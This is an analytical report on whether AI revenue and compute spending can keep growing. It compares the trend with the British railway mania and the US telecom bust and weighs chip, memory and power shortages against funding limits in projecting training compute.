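You and Bye describe two ways to interpret the growth in AI revenue. In the first, it may come from a surge of adoption that fades once most of the likely customers have the product. ChatGPT set off such a surge, and OpenAI went from $28 million of revenue in 2022 to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023. Its growth then slowed to about 3× in 2024. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, may have set off another surge when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, revenue growth will keep slowing as software companies finish adopting coding agents.

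The other reading is that each improvement in the models lets them do more kinds of paid work, which starts a new wave of adoption before the last has ended. Growth would then continue as long as the models improve. It can't stay at 3× a year for very long, because at that rate AI revenue would equal the present world economy in about six years. Growth must slow before then unless AI transforms the economy.

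Forecasters have expected the slowdown too early before. Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI extrapolated the two companies' revenue and noted that Anthropic's growth might already have slowed from 10× to 7× a year, and that both companies expected slower growth than the trend implied. Anthropic then more than tripled its run rate in one quarter.

Existing customers account for much of that growth. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that customers who were already paying for Claude a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. This favors continuing automation over a surge of first-time buyers, but only weakly. A company that extends coding agents from one team to all its programmers also spends several times as much, but its spending then stops growing.

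The third-quarter slowdown at Anthropic doesn't settle the matter either. Mowshowitz attributes it partly to complaints about Anthropic's models and the strength of OpenAI's, and expects growth to recover. OpenAI grew nearly 50% in the same quarter, so the two companies together were still growing almost fivefold a year. OpenAI's later stall may likewise reflect customers choosing Claude or Google's models. Switching between developers cancels out in the industry's total revenue, so that total is a better guide than any one company's revenue.

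Three developments would be evidence of continuing automation: rising revenue from work other than coding, further spending increases by customers who have had agents for more than a year, and growth that continues despite price cuts. If revenue instead jumped after each major release and then went flat, with smaller jumps each time, a surge would be the more likely explanation.

If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate exceeds $300 billion by August 2027, You and Bye expect AI to eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, even if models stop improving then. If OpenAI were still at $50 billion, Anthropic would have to reach $250 billion, nearly four times its third-quarter rate.

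## What happened to spending, capacity and use when earlier booms ended?

Some of the largest build-outs of earlier fast-growing technologies ended in heavy losses for investors. In the two best-documented cases, British railways in the 1840s and US telecommunications around 2000, yearly investment fell by more than half within three years of its peak, while use kept growing. Training compute depends mostly on spending, so in a similar bust it would probably follow investment more closely than use.

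### British railways in the 1840s

Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the mileage it authorized each year is a good record of the companies' plans. Andrew Odlyzko reports in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) that the total rose from 91 miles in 1843 to 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Private investors, mostly individuals, put up almost all the money. The table gives his figures for selected years.

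| Year | Investment (£ million) | Miles open | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | 2,044 | 4.5 | 2,202 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 8.4 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5,345 | 9.8 | 1,833 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 12.7 | 1,918 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 7,336 | 15.0 | 2,045 |
| 1860 | 10.9 | 10,433 | 26.4 | 2,530 |

British railway investment grew 74% a year from 1843 to 1847, slightly faster than hyperscaler capex has grown since early 2023. At its peak it equaled 7.3% of Britain's GDP, which Odlyzko equates to more than $1 trillion a year in the US economy of 2009. It then fell 70% in three years and 78% in five.

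During the Railway Mania, share prices began falling two years before investment did. A railway share index fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, according to Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012). Spending kept rising until 1847 because companies usually needed about a year after approval to start building and several more to finish. Investors could also pay for their shares in instalments, as the website *Railway Mania* explains, so much of the money came in after the shares had gone on sale. By 1850 few shareholders were enthusiastic, but they preferred finishing a line and earning a small return to abandoning it and earning nothing.

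Planned railway lines were much easier to abandon than half-built ones. Parliament authorized about 9,400 miles between 1844 and 1847, but eight miles in 1850. Even by 1860, the network had grown by only about 8,300 miles.

The railways kept growing throughout the slump. Track in service rose 68% between 1847 and 1850, and revenue rose 51%. Prices in general fell by about a quarter over those three years, so traffic probably grew faster than revenue.

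Promoters told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. The lines cost 50% to 100% more than that and brought in roughly £1,000 to £1,500. Yearly revenue was about 3% to 5% of the construction cost, instead of the promised 10%, and the companies still had to pay their operating costs out of it. The table shows higher revenue per mile because it includes older lines on better routes.

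Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, asked why established railway companies joined an expansion that hurt their shareholders. They reconstructed the network from timetables and checked, for each stretch of line, whether passengers could still complete their journeys by rail without it. Passengers had no alternative to 67% of the stretches in 1843, but by 1850 only 18% of those same stretches still had a monopoly. New lines also reached areas with much smaller populations.

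Campbell and Turner compare the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. They might all have been better off if none had expanded, but each did better by expanding once its rivals had started. Hyperscalers face similar pressure if they expect a competitor to win the customers they turn away. Investment can then exceed what the industry can repay, even if no company makes an obvious mistake.

Busy trains were no protection either. The ten largest railways increased their receipts by 42% between 1842 and 1846 with only 25% more track. Revenue per mile for the whole industry peaked in 1845, just as investors were committing the most money. It fell 27% over the next three years as the new lines opened. (Odlyzko's 2012 paper gives higher revenue per mile and a steeper fall, but the decline is clear in both.)

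### US telecommunications around 2000

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened US phone markets to more competition just as the public was starting to use the Internet. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) date the investment boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They attribute both to changes in technology and regulation that made forecasts highly uncertain and, in the end, highly inaccurate.

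The table combines spending by US phone, wireless and cable companies, from USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024), with two measures of Internet traffic. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) gives estimates of traffic on the main US networks each December, in terabytes (TB) per month. Wikipedia's *Internet traffic* reproduces the equipment maker Cisco's estimates of worldwide traffic, in petabytes (PB, or thousands of terabytes).

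| Year | US capex ($ billion) | US traffic (TB a month) | World traffic (PB a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 55.1 | 1,500 | 1.9 |
| 1998 | 71.8 | 5,000–8,000 | 12 |
| 2000 | 118.1 | 20,000–35,000 | 84 |
| 2001 | 111.5 | 40,000–70,000 | 197 |
| 2002 | 72.0 | 80,000–140,000 | 405 |
| 2003 | 57.0 | no estimate | 784 |
| 2004 | 57.5 | no estimate | 1,477 |

Capex grew 21% a year from 1996 to 2000 and then fell 52% in three years. Most of the fall came in 2002, two years after the peak. Extending the 1996–2000 trend to 2003 would have given about $209 billion, nearly four times the actual figure. Capex in 2024 was $89.6 billion, according to USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025), still below its 2000 level even without adjusting for inflation.

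Internet traffic growth slowed little, if at all, when the bubble burst. Odlyzko's figures show traffic doubling every year through the crash. Cisco's figures imply that growth slowed modestly, from about 2.6× a year before 2000 to 2.1× a year from 2000 to 2003. *Internet Traffic Growth* likewise found that traffic had nearly doubled each year since 1997 and was still growing at close to that pace after the crash.

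### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Yearly doubling is very fast, but investors had paid for networks that needed much faster traffic growth. A 1998 US Commerce Department report repeated a claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5× a year. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecom regulator, as writing that data traffic doubled every 90 days in 1999.

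The claim had once been roughly true. Odlyzko's estimates of internet traffic rise from 16.3 terabytes a month in 1994 to 1,500 in 1996, almost tenfold a year. Growth then slowed to about 2× a year, but people kept quoting the old rate. OpenAI's 2018 estimate that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months was also accurate for a few years before growth slowed.

Some of the confusion came from mixing up how much capacity carriers had built with how much their customers used. The network capacity of UUNET, one of the largest Internet carriers, grew about sevenfold a year between mid-1997 and mid-1999. In 2000, its chief scientist said the network had consistently grown tenfold a year. Odlyzko applied that rate backward from the mid-1997 capacity and found that UUNET's network would have been implausibly small in 1994.

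The other mistake was to apply Internet growth to the whole network. At the end of 1997, the Internet used only about 10% of the bandwidth on US long-distance networks. Voice calls used 45% and were growing 10% a year. Private business lines and similar data services used the other 45% and were growing 40% a year. If the Internet kept doubling annually, total demand after four years would be

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.0

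times its 1997 level, which matches the growth of about 4× that Odlyzko measured. If Internet traffic had instead doubled every 100 days, Internet demand alone would have reached about 2,500 times the bandwidth of the entire 1997 network.

From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the miles of fiber that telecom carriers had laid grew fivefold, and new equipment let each fiber carry about 100 times as much data. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold. By 2002, one fiber with the latest equipment could carry 800 gigabits per second, while all US Internet backbone traffic averaged about 300. The research firm TeleGeography estimated that carriers were using only 2.7% of the fiber they had installed. The price of bandwidth fell about 65% a year for two years.

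### When the suppliers were also the lenders

Equipment makers had helped to finance the boom by lending to their own customers. Lucent, then one of the largest makers of phone network equipment, reported that its commitments to lend to customers or guarantee their debts reached $8.1 billion in September 2000 (Lucent 2002). Suppliers often had to offer this financing to win a contract, and if one refused, a competitor would usually agree.

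Equipment makers' loans to their customers went bad quickly. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* (2001) describes the failure of Winstar, a wireless start-up to which Lucent had extended $2 billion and Cisco $500 million. Winstar sued Lucent for $10 billion, accusing it of breaking their financing agreement. Lucent denied wrongdoing. Nortel had extended $150 million to NETtel, and the highest bid for NETtel's assets in bankruptcy was $21.4 million.

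Lucent took charges of about $2.6 billion on customer financing over two years. By September 2002, it expected to lose about $950 million of the $1.1 billion that customers still owed or that it had guaranteed. It had tried to sell its loans to banks and other investors but could not sell many on reasonable terms.

Lucent and Nortel cut their customer financing when customers needed it most. Lucent's commitments fell 84% in two years, to $1.3 billion, and Nortel's fell from $4.1 billion to $2.8 billion in one quarter. Lost sales hurt Lucent much more than bad loans did. Its revenue fell 26% in fiscal 2001 and 42% in fiscal 2002, leaving it 57% below the 2000 level.

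Supplier lending was not large enough to explain the whole crash. Lucent, Nortel and Cisco together had about $14 billion in commitments or available financing at around the peak, or about 12% of US telecom capex in 2000. Even if all of it had funded US networks in a single year, its withdrawal would have accounted for less than a quarter of the $61 billion fall in capex. The actual share was smaller, since the commitments were worldwide and customers had not drawn all of them. (By comparison, suppliers' support for Anthropic's chips and OpenAI's Ohio site comes to roughly 17% of this year's hyperscaler capex.)

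Established companies also cut spending. Lucent estimated that large service providers, mainly in the fixed-line market, had cut capex by more than 25% since the end of 2001. It blamed the general economic slowdown and excess capacity as well as bankruptcies and scarce capital.

### Chips in the 2001 slump

The semiconductor industry had its own bust at the same time. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, from roughly $204 billion to $139 billion, and did not regain their 2000 level until 2004. Chipmakers cut their capital spending by roughly half between 2000 and 2002.

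The chips kept improving. Intel's first Pentium 4 processor, released in late 2000, had 42 million transistors, or about 0.2 million per square millimeter. The version Intel released in early 2004 had 125 million, or about 1.1 million per square millimeter.

Technical progress continued because the leading chipmakers kept funding it. Intel's revenue fell by about a fifth in 2001, but it raised its capex to about $7.3 billion and introduced its next manufacturing process on schedule. A chipmaker that skipped a generation could have lost its customers to competitors. Companies cut spending on extra capacity more heavily, so total investment fell much further than investment in making the best chips more advanced.

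### Why use kept growing

The table compares railways and telecommunications before and after investment peaked, using the railway and Cisco figures above.

| | Railways (peak 1847) | US telecom (peak 2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, four years before the peak | +74% a year | +21% a year |
| Investment, three years after the peak | −70% in total | −52% in total |
| Use, four years before the peak | revenue +17% a year | traffic 2.6× a year |
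| Use, three years after the peak | revenue +15% a year | traffic 2.1× a year |
| Capacity | track +68% in the three years after the peak | about 500× from 1997 to 2001, mostly unused |
| Forecast | £2,000 of revenue per mile | traffic doubles every 100 days |
| Outcome | £1,000 to £1,500 on new lines | traffic doubled about once a year |

Use slowed a little in both cases, but far less than investment. One reason is that the owner of a finished railway or cable will keep running it as long as customers pay more than it costs to operate. If the owner goes bankrupt, a new one can buy the asset cheaply and lower prices, which encourages more use.

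The other reason is that investment is yearly spending, while track and cable accumulate over decades. A network keeps growing as long as companies add more than wears out. British railways, for example, added 1,300 miles between 1848 and 1850 while investment was falling. Continued growth in capacity or use is therefore weak evidence that investment won't fall.

### Which kind of series is training compute?

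Spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, so a bust would probably slow that growth sharply. Internet traffic could keep doubling after the telecom bust because sending more data over idle fiber cost almost nothing. But a larger training run takes more chips or more time on them, and developers have to pay for that with revenue or investors' money.

If hyperscaler capex followed the path of US telecom capex after 2000, spending in the third year after the peak would be 48% of the peak. If price-performance also kept improving 1.49× a year, each dollar would buy 3.3 times as much computing power, so companies would buy about 1.6 times as much as in the peak year. If spending on the largest training run followed the same path, the largest run that year would also be about 1.6 times as large as at the peak, compared with 125 times if the size of the largest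 run grew 5× a year.

Total AI computing power would hold up better than purchases because it includes chips bought in earlier years. If chips last five years and purchases had been growing 2.5× a year before the peak, the world's installed computing power would still grow about 3.5-fold in the three years after it, compared with almost 16-fold on the earlier trend. People could keep using more AI every year throughout such a bust, just as they used more of the Internet after 2000.

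Frontier developers might protect spending on their largest training runs, as Intel did for its new processes. If costs have kept growing 3.5× a year since Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would cost about $3 billion. At the same growth rate, the largest run would cost about $10 billion a year later, $35 billion after two years and $124 billion after three. Under the telecom path, hyperscaler capex would be about $460 billion in the second year and $360 billion in the third. A developer could plausibly fund a $35 billion run by cutting other spending, but $124 billion would be about a third of the five hyperscalers' combined capex.

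Existing chips would allow a similar delay. A frontier training run uses only a small share of the world's AI chips, so runs could in principle keep growing 5× a year for about 2.3 years even if companies stopped adding chips. The limit would come sooner in practice because no developer could rent every chip. If chip rents collapsed, as bandwidth prices did, runs would also cost less for as long as the chips lasted.

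Training compute therefore follows investment with a delay. It could stay near its trend for one or two years after capex started to fall, then drop far below that trend.

### How the AI build-out differs

Chips lose their value much faster than track or fiber. British companies were still running railway lines built in the 1840s decades later. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, warns that AI chips could become economically obsolete within two or three years. If AI investment collapsed, whoever took over the chips would own assets that lost value every year.

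Replacing old chips would sustain only a low level of spending, because new chips can match them for a fraction of the original price. Buildings and power connections would last longer and could be reused for newer chips. After the telecom crash, carriers could similarly pull new fiber through empty conduits they already had, although some of the fiber laid around 2000 probably never carried any data because better fiber replaced it.

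Today's largest spenders are also profitable, unlike Winstar. S&P Global concludes that the AI build-out has not yet developed the financing weaknesses that made the dot-com one fragile. But its investment intensity, which S&P Global measures as capex divided by depreciation, is already higher than at the dot-com peak. Profit does much more to prevent default than to prevent capex cuts. Established railways paid good dividends before 1845, but their shareholders still lost heavily. Large phone companies survived the telecom crash but cut their spending.

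AI spending is more concentrated than spending was in either earlier boom. About 1,260 railway companies were trying to submit plans to Parliament in the autumn of 1845. The five hyperscalers made up 13% of capex by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and analysts expect 52% by 2028. A few companies with large cash flows can keep spending through a bad year that would have stopped hundreds of start-ups, but a change of plan at one or two of them would noticeably change the worldwide total.

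AI capacity is in use, while most telecommunications fiber was unused in 2001. Carriers had built a glut while the Wall Street analyst Jack Grubman was predicting that bandwidth would be "chronically scarce." The difference from the railways, which were busiest in 1845, is much smaller. High use today is weak evidence of what prices will be after several more years of construction.

Spending forecasts, at least, are also more cautious than they were in 1999. S&P Global reports that analysts expect the five hyperscalers to spend $5.3 trillion by 2030. If that total covers 2026 to 2030 and spending in 2026 is $750 billion, spending would grow by an average of about 17% a year after 2026. Investors who already expect a slowdown should be less shocked by one. Forecasters who extend the 70% trend to 2030 are assuming much more investment than these analysts expect.

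Storm is much more pessimistic and expects the AI bubble to burst soon, partly because customers will not pay enough for AI services. That claim now looks weaker, since OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate more than tripled between the start of 2026 and August. Storm's warning that AI companies would have to borrow heavily against short-lived hardware is better supported, since hyperscaler capex now exceeds operating cash flow.

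### How often do booms end in a bust?

People remember the railway mania and the telecom crash because they ended badly, but they rarely name build-outs that level off quietly. A list of remembered booms is therefore a biased sample that makes collapse look almost inevitable.

One way to reduce the bias is to count every upswing in a long investment series, not just the famous ones. The table covers Odlyzko's railway figures from 1830 to 1860 and USTelecom's figures from 1996 to 2024, and includes every rise of at least 20% that has since reversed.

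| Industry | Upswing | Peak relative to start | Later fall from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1834–1839 | 10× | 56% by 1843 |
| British railways | 1843–1847 | 9.1× | 78% by 1852 |
| British railways | 1852–1854 | 1.3× | 29% by 1856 |
| US telecom | 1996–2000 | 2.1× | 52% by 2003 |
| US telecom | 2003–2008 | 1.2× | 9% by 2009 |
| US telecom | 2009–2014 | 1.2× | 4% by 2016 |
| US telecom | 2020–2022 | 1.3× | 12.5% by 2024 |

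Investment fell by more than half after each of the three upswings in which it had more than doubled, but after none of the four smaller upswings. US industries that raised investment most during the 1990s boom also tended to cut it most in the bust. Hyperscaler capex has more than quadrupled since early 2023, which puts it among the large upswings.

Three large upswings are far too few for a reliable base rate, and they come from two industries chosen because they had famous busts. A proper estimate would need large investment booms from many industries, selected by size alone before anyone looked at how they ended. Without that, the table supports only the conclusion that big rises in investment often reverse and that the reversals can be large.

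Later telecom upswings ended without a comparable bust. US companies built mobile broadband, smartphone networks and 5G in the two decades after the crash, and their annual capital spending never fell more than 13% below its most recent peak. USTelecom attributes the weaker spending of 2024 partly to higher interest rates and partly to companies using up equipment they had stockpiled during supply shortages.

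A large fall in investment doesn't prove that the boom was a mistake. Railway investment fell 56% after 1839, but according to *This time is different*, the lines from that boom gave investors satisfactory returns, though much lower than promoters had promised. A forecaster in 1839 could have been right about the value of railways but badly wrong about spending over the next four years. Odlyzko attributes the disaster of the 1840s partly to this earlier success, which had led investors to believe that doubts about railways were usually wrong.

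## How can a shortage of money be told from a shortage of chips and power?

Growth in AI compute can slow even when investors are eager to pay, because factories can't make enough chips or memory, or because finished data centers have no electricity. A test for a break in the compute trend can't distinguish such a shortage from a funding reversal, since either one leaves fewer chips in service than the trend implies.

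The cause of a slowdown affects how long it lasts. When supply is short, buyers still have money, and purchases can recover as new factories and power plants open, typically within two to five years. A funding reversal can last much longer. US telecom companies, for example, were still spending less in 2024 than in 2000. A forecaster who mistook a memory shortage for a loss of investors would probably expect too long a slowdown, and vice versa.

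### Larger projects take longer

In 2025, Epoch AI gave the main account of why compute growth might slow for physical reasons. It argued that larger projects take longer to go from planning a new model to deploying it.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
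| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that stock was growing about 2.2× a year. This trend would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

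The delay is so long because it accumulates. Growth of 2.2× a year is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each year's expansion takes about four months longer than the one before. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little more than five such expansions, and the extra time (four months, then eight, and so on) adds up to about five years.

Lead times alone would not slow growth this much, because an investor who was certain of the returns could pay for several expansions at once. Epoch AI assumes that investors instead expand in steps and wait to see what each one earns. It notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met with disbelief when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Epoch AI's explanation therefore depends on both a physical delay and a financial condition, which is investors' uncertainty about returns.

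Epoch AI also listed reasons the delay might be shorter. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. Better ways to predict a model's economic value could also let investors commit sooner.

### How the forecast has held up

So far, construction has been faster than Epoch AI expected. In 2025, it wrote that Meta's Hyperion data center would arrive in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028.

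Gigawatt-scale sites now take about 2.1 years to build, measured from land clearing to the first gigawatt of power capacity. Individual sites have taken, or are likely to take, between 1 and 3.6 years. Epoch AI bases these figures on satellite images and permits, which appear only at intervals, so the dates are approximate. The 2.1-year figure is at the low end of the range in the table, but it leaves out planning and training.

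Spending has not slowed either. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. Growth in its power capacity may be slowing a little, from about 3× a year between 2023 and 2025 to about 2.5× a year through 2027, if OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 means 12 gigawatts.

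Longer lead times have not slowed growth much, because investors have not waited for returns. Hutcheson found that lenders provided $15.2 billion for Anthropic's five data centers before construction began. The argument that longer lead times slow growth may apply better to chip factories, which have the longest lead times.

Gaps between large projects can look like a shortage of money. Epoch AI expects no data center to be meaningfully larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 (about 1.5 million H100-equivalents) until the second half of 2027. Two much larger sites, including Hyperion, should then bring the size of the largest data center back to its trend. Someone looking at the data in mid-2027 might conclude that investors had lost interest, even though companies chose those two sites years earlier.

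### Power and buildings

According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3× a year. Its computing capacity has grown faster, at 3.3× a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

US AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US power generation capacity, but about 90% of Britain's. Power therefore strongly affects where companies can build, though the United States has enough capacity for this build-out.

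Electrical equipment may be harder to get. *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), a memo from the investment firm Tomales Bay Capital, put the wait for transformers at more than 160 weeks in May. That is a year longer than it takes to build a gigawatt site, so companies that finish in two years must have ordered transformers early or found another source. One investor memo is weak evidence for the exact figure.

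Buildings seem less likely to limit growth in 2027. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts due that year at just 40 sites in an advanced stage of construction. Brad Gerstner, an investor, had guessed that companies would complete only about 25 gigawatts worldwide. The three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this construction, but their count covers only a small share of the sites it tracks. They suggest that the shortage could move from data centers to chips.

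### How long a training run can last

Training time could also limit compute growth even if funding did not change. Epoch AI estimated that the length of frontier training runs had grown 1.4× a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

To find this limit, Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and chip price-performance 1.35×. Together they improve at a continuous rate of g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 a year. If a run has to finish on a fixed date and lasts L years, its technology is L years old by the end, so its effective compute is proportional to

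L × exp(−gL).

This is largest when L = 1/g, or about 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend since 2020 continues, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

Frontier runs seem to have settled at about two months, well short of this limit. By the formula, a two-month run gets half the effective compute of an 8.6-month run on the same chip budget, so developers lose less by stopping early than the difference in length suggests. Lengthening runs to 8.6 months would raise raw compute 4.3-fold, less than one year of growth at 5×. If run length had been growing 1.4× a year and then stopped growing, compute growth would slow from 5× to about 3.6× a year, even if cluster spending kept growing as before.

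### The memory shortage of 2026

The clearest physical shortage in late 2026 is of DRAM, the fast memory that holds data while a chip is working. Contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, according to *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. TrendForce expected a further 20% rise in the fourth quarter, which would roughly triple prices in nine months.

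第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that TrendForce later lowered its forecast of fourth-quarter price growth for ordinary DRAM to 10% to 15%. One reason is that long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of all purchases. Slower price growth therefore does not prove that the shortage is easing.

Manufacturers can ration memory instead of raising its price. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, Han (2026) reported that industry sources expected leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50% less DRAM for two to three quarters, but TrendForce expected total shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter. The cuts may apply only to some customers or products, so the size of the shortage is uncertain.

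TrendForce expects DRAM to stay scarce throughout 2027, but with smaller price rises each quarter. Its forecasts in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) add up to a price increase of 8% to 31% over the year. By contrast, NAND flash, the memory used for long-term storage, is already in oversupply. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects NAND prices to fall from the second quarter of 2027.

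### What prices and queues reveal

Limited supply and limited funding both reduce the number of chips companies install, but they usually push prices in opposite directions. When supply is limited, buyers compete for too few chips, so prices rise and queues lengthen. When funding is limited, some buyers cancel orders, and owners of idle chips cut rental prices. Lenders also charge more, so credit spreads widen.

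| Indicator | Supply limit | Funding limit | Reading in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM contract prices | rise | fall | up 40% in the third quarter and an expected 10–15% in the fourth: supply |
| Server orders | backlogs grow | customers cancel | Dell had a $95 billion backlog at the end of July: supply |
| Chip rental prices | rise | fall | falling in November, after a 30% rise by May: unclear |
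| Credit spreads for AI companies | change little | widen | wider, especially for weak borrowers: funding |
| Reasons for cutting spending plans | late deliveries | too little cash or credit | Microsoft cited late deliveries: supply |

Dell's figures are the best measure of a queue for AI servers. In the quarter to July, Dell took $60.9 billion of orders for AI servers but recorded only $16.4 billion of revenue from them, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). At that rate, the backlog would take nearly six quarters to clear. Customers were also waiting for AI services in April, when Axios reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages.

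Rental prices are the main evidence against a continuing chip shortage. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. Buyers may have run short of money, but it is also possible that new chips had caught up with demand or that customers wanted less computing. OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing by then. Export controls could also leave servers unsold by cutting off foreign buyers.

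Chip sales and installed capacity help to distinguish these explanations. Falling rents would mean that supply was catching up if chip sales were growing fast, but would point to weaker funding or demand if sales were slowing. Installed computing capacity had grown 2.6× in a year by the autumn, which favors the supply explanation, but most of that growth came before the overhang. Fourth-quarter sales will be better evidence.

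Rental prices are also hard to measure. In mid-October, the price of renting an H100 was $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A forecaster who switched from advertised prices to transactions would see a 22% fall caused only by the change of measure.

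The price of long contracts relative to short ones is a clue to how long buyers expect a shortage to last. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that contracts of three to six months cost about $40 million a year per megawatt, while five-year contracts cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million, or 24% to 47% as much. Some of this discount is normal, because chips lose value as better ones arrive. If rents fell in line with the 1.49× yearly improvement in price-performance, a five-year contract would average a little over half the first-year rate. The actual discount is larger, which suggests that buyers expect today's scarcity to ease within five years, although they may also pay extra for short contracts to keep the freedom to leave.

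### Money can be short for some buyers and chips for others

Contrary to what memory prices suggest, The Information called capital, not compute, the main bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips, CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. Such companies have to borrow heavily to buy chips. Hutcheson's more optimistic conclusion is based on Anthropic, which lenders trust much more than CoreWeave.

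Money and chips can be short at the same time. If a financially weak company cancels an order during a chip shortage, a hyperscaler can take the chips, and total compute does not change. Funding then affects who gets the chips but not how many are available. Funding limits the industry's total compute only when stronger buyers stop taking the chips that weaker ones give up. Unsold servers are therefore a stronger sign of an industry-wide shortage of money than high interest rates on loans to CoreWeave.

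### How the two shortages interact

Shortages make companies commit money earlier. North American cloud companies have signed multi-year agreements for memory, and some suppliers now want payment in advance, so companies need more cash before they receive the hardware. Because lead times are several years, they also have to order before they know what their last expansion will earn. If AI revenue disappoints, the new capacity will arrive when buyers have less money, and a supply shortage could turn directly into a glut.

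Scarcity also raises capex without adding compute. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that major cloud companies' capex would rise 98% in 2026, and that memory would make up 47% of the total. If those companies pay twice as much for memory on average as in 2025, the same purchases would cost 23.5% less at 2025 prices, and capex would grow about 51% instead of 98%.

TrendForce forecast that capex would grow 50% in 2027 and that memory would make up 68% of it. For every $100 of capex in 2026, the total would then rise to $150, but spending on everything except memory would fall from $53 to $48. That forecast is probably too extreme, because with capex of $1.5 trillion it would mean about $1 trillion of spending on memory, nearly two-thirds of the $1.57 trillion that TrendForce now expects all memory makers to earn that year.

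So far, the effect on compute has been smaller than the effect on spending. Installed capacity grew quickly through the third quarter, probably in part because companies had ordered much of the hardware before memory prices tripled. The number of AI servers is growing more slowly than spending, with growth of about 32% in 2026 according to TrendForce, but newer servers are more powerful.

Capex could therefore stay on its 70% trend while growth in compute slowed, and a forecaster watching only capex would miss the slowdown. When the shortage ends, the forecaster could instead mistake cheaper hardware for a funding reversal. If memory prices halved while memory made up 47% of capex, companies could buy the same hardware for 23.5% less, so their spending could fall without reducing the compute they bought.

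## How much confidence does a straight-line projection deserve?

Extending the past growth of training compute gives a single number for 2030. Confidence in that number should depend partly on how much smaller the largest training run would be if funding tightened, which can be calculated. Estimates of how a smaller run would affect AI capabilities depend on a disputed model of AI research. Nobody can measure the probability of a funding reversal directly, but a forecaster can estimate it and work out the consequences.

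### Four years with less money

Compute growth equals spending growth times price-performance growth. The table applies this to the largest training run over four years, with price-performance improving 1.49× a year in every row.

| Spending on the largest run | Compute after four years | Trend growth that would give the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on trend | 625× | 4 years |
| Grows 23% a year | 11× | 1.5 years |
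| Stays flat | 5× | 1 year |
| Halves, then stays flat | 2.5× | 7 months |

The top row uses the observed fivefold yearly growth. The 23% in the next row is the recent growth rate of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, so that row describes companies that lose outside money and build only from their own earnings. The halving case resembles the three years after 2000, when US telecom companies cut their spending by roughly half. The size of a run depends on what the developer spends on that run, so it doesn't matter whether spending halves at once or over four years.

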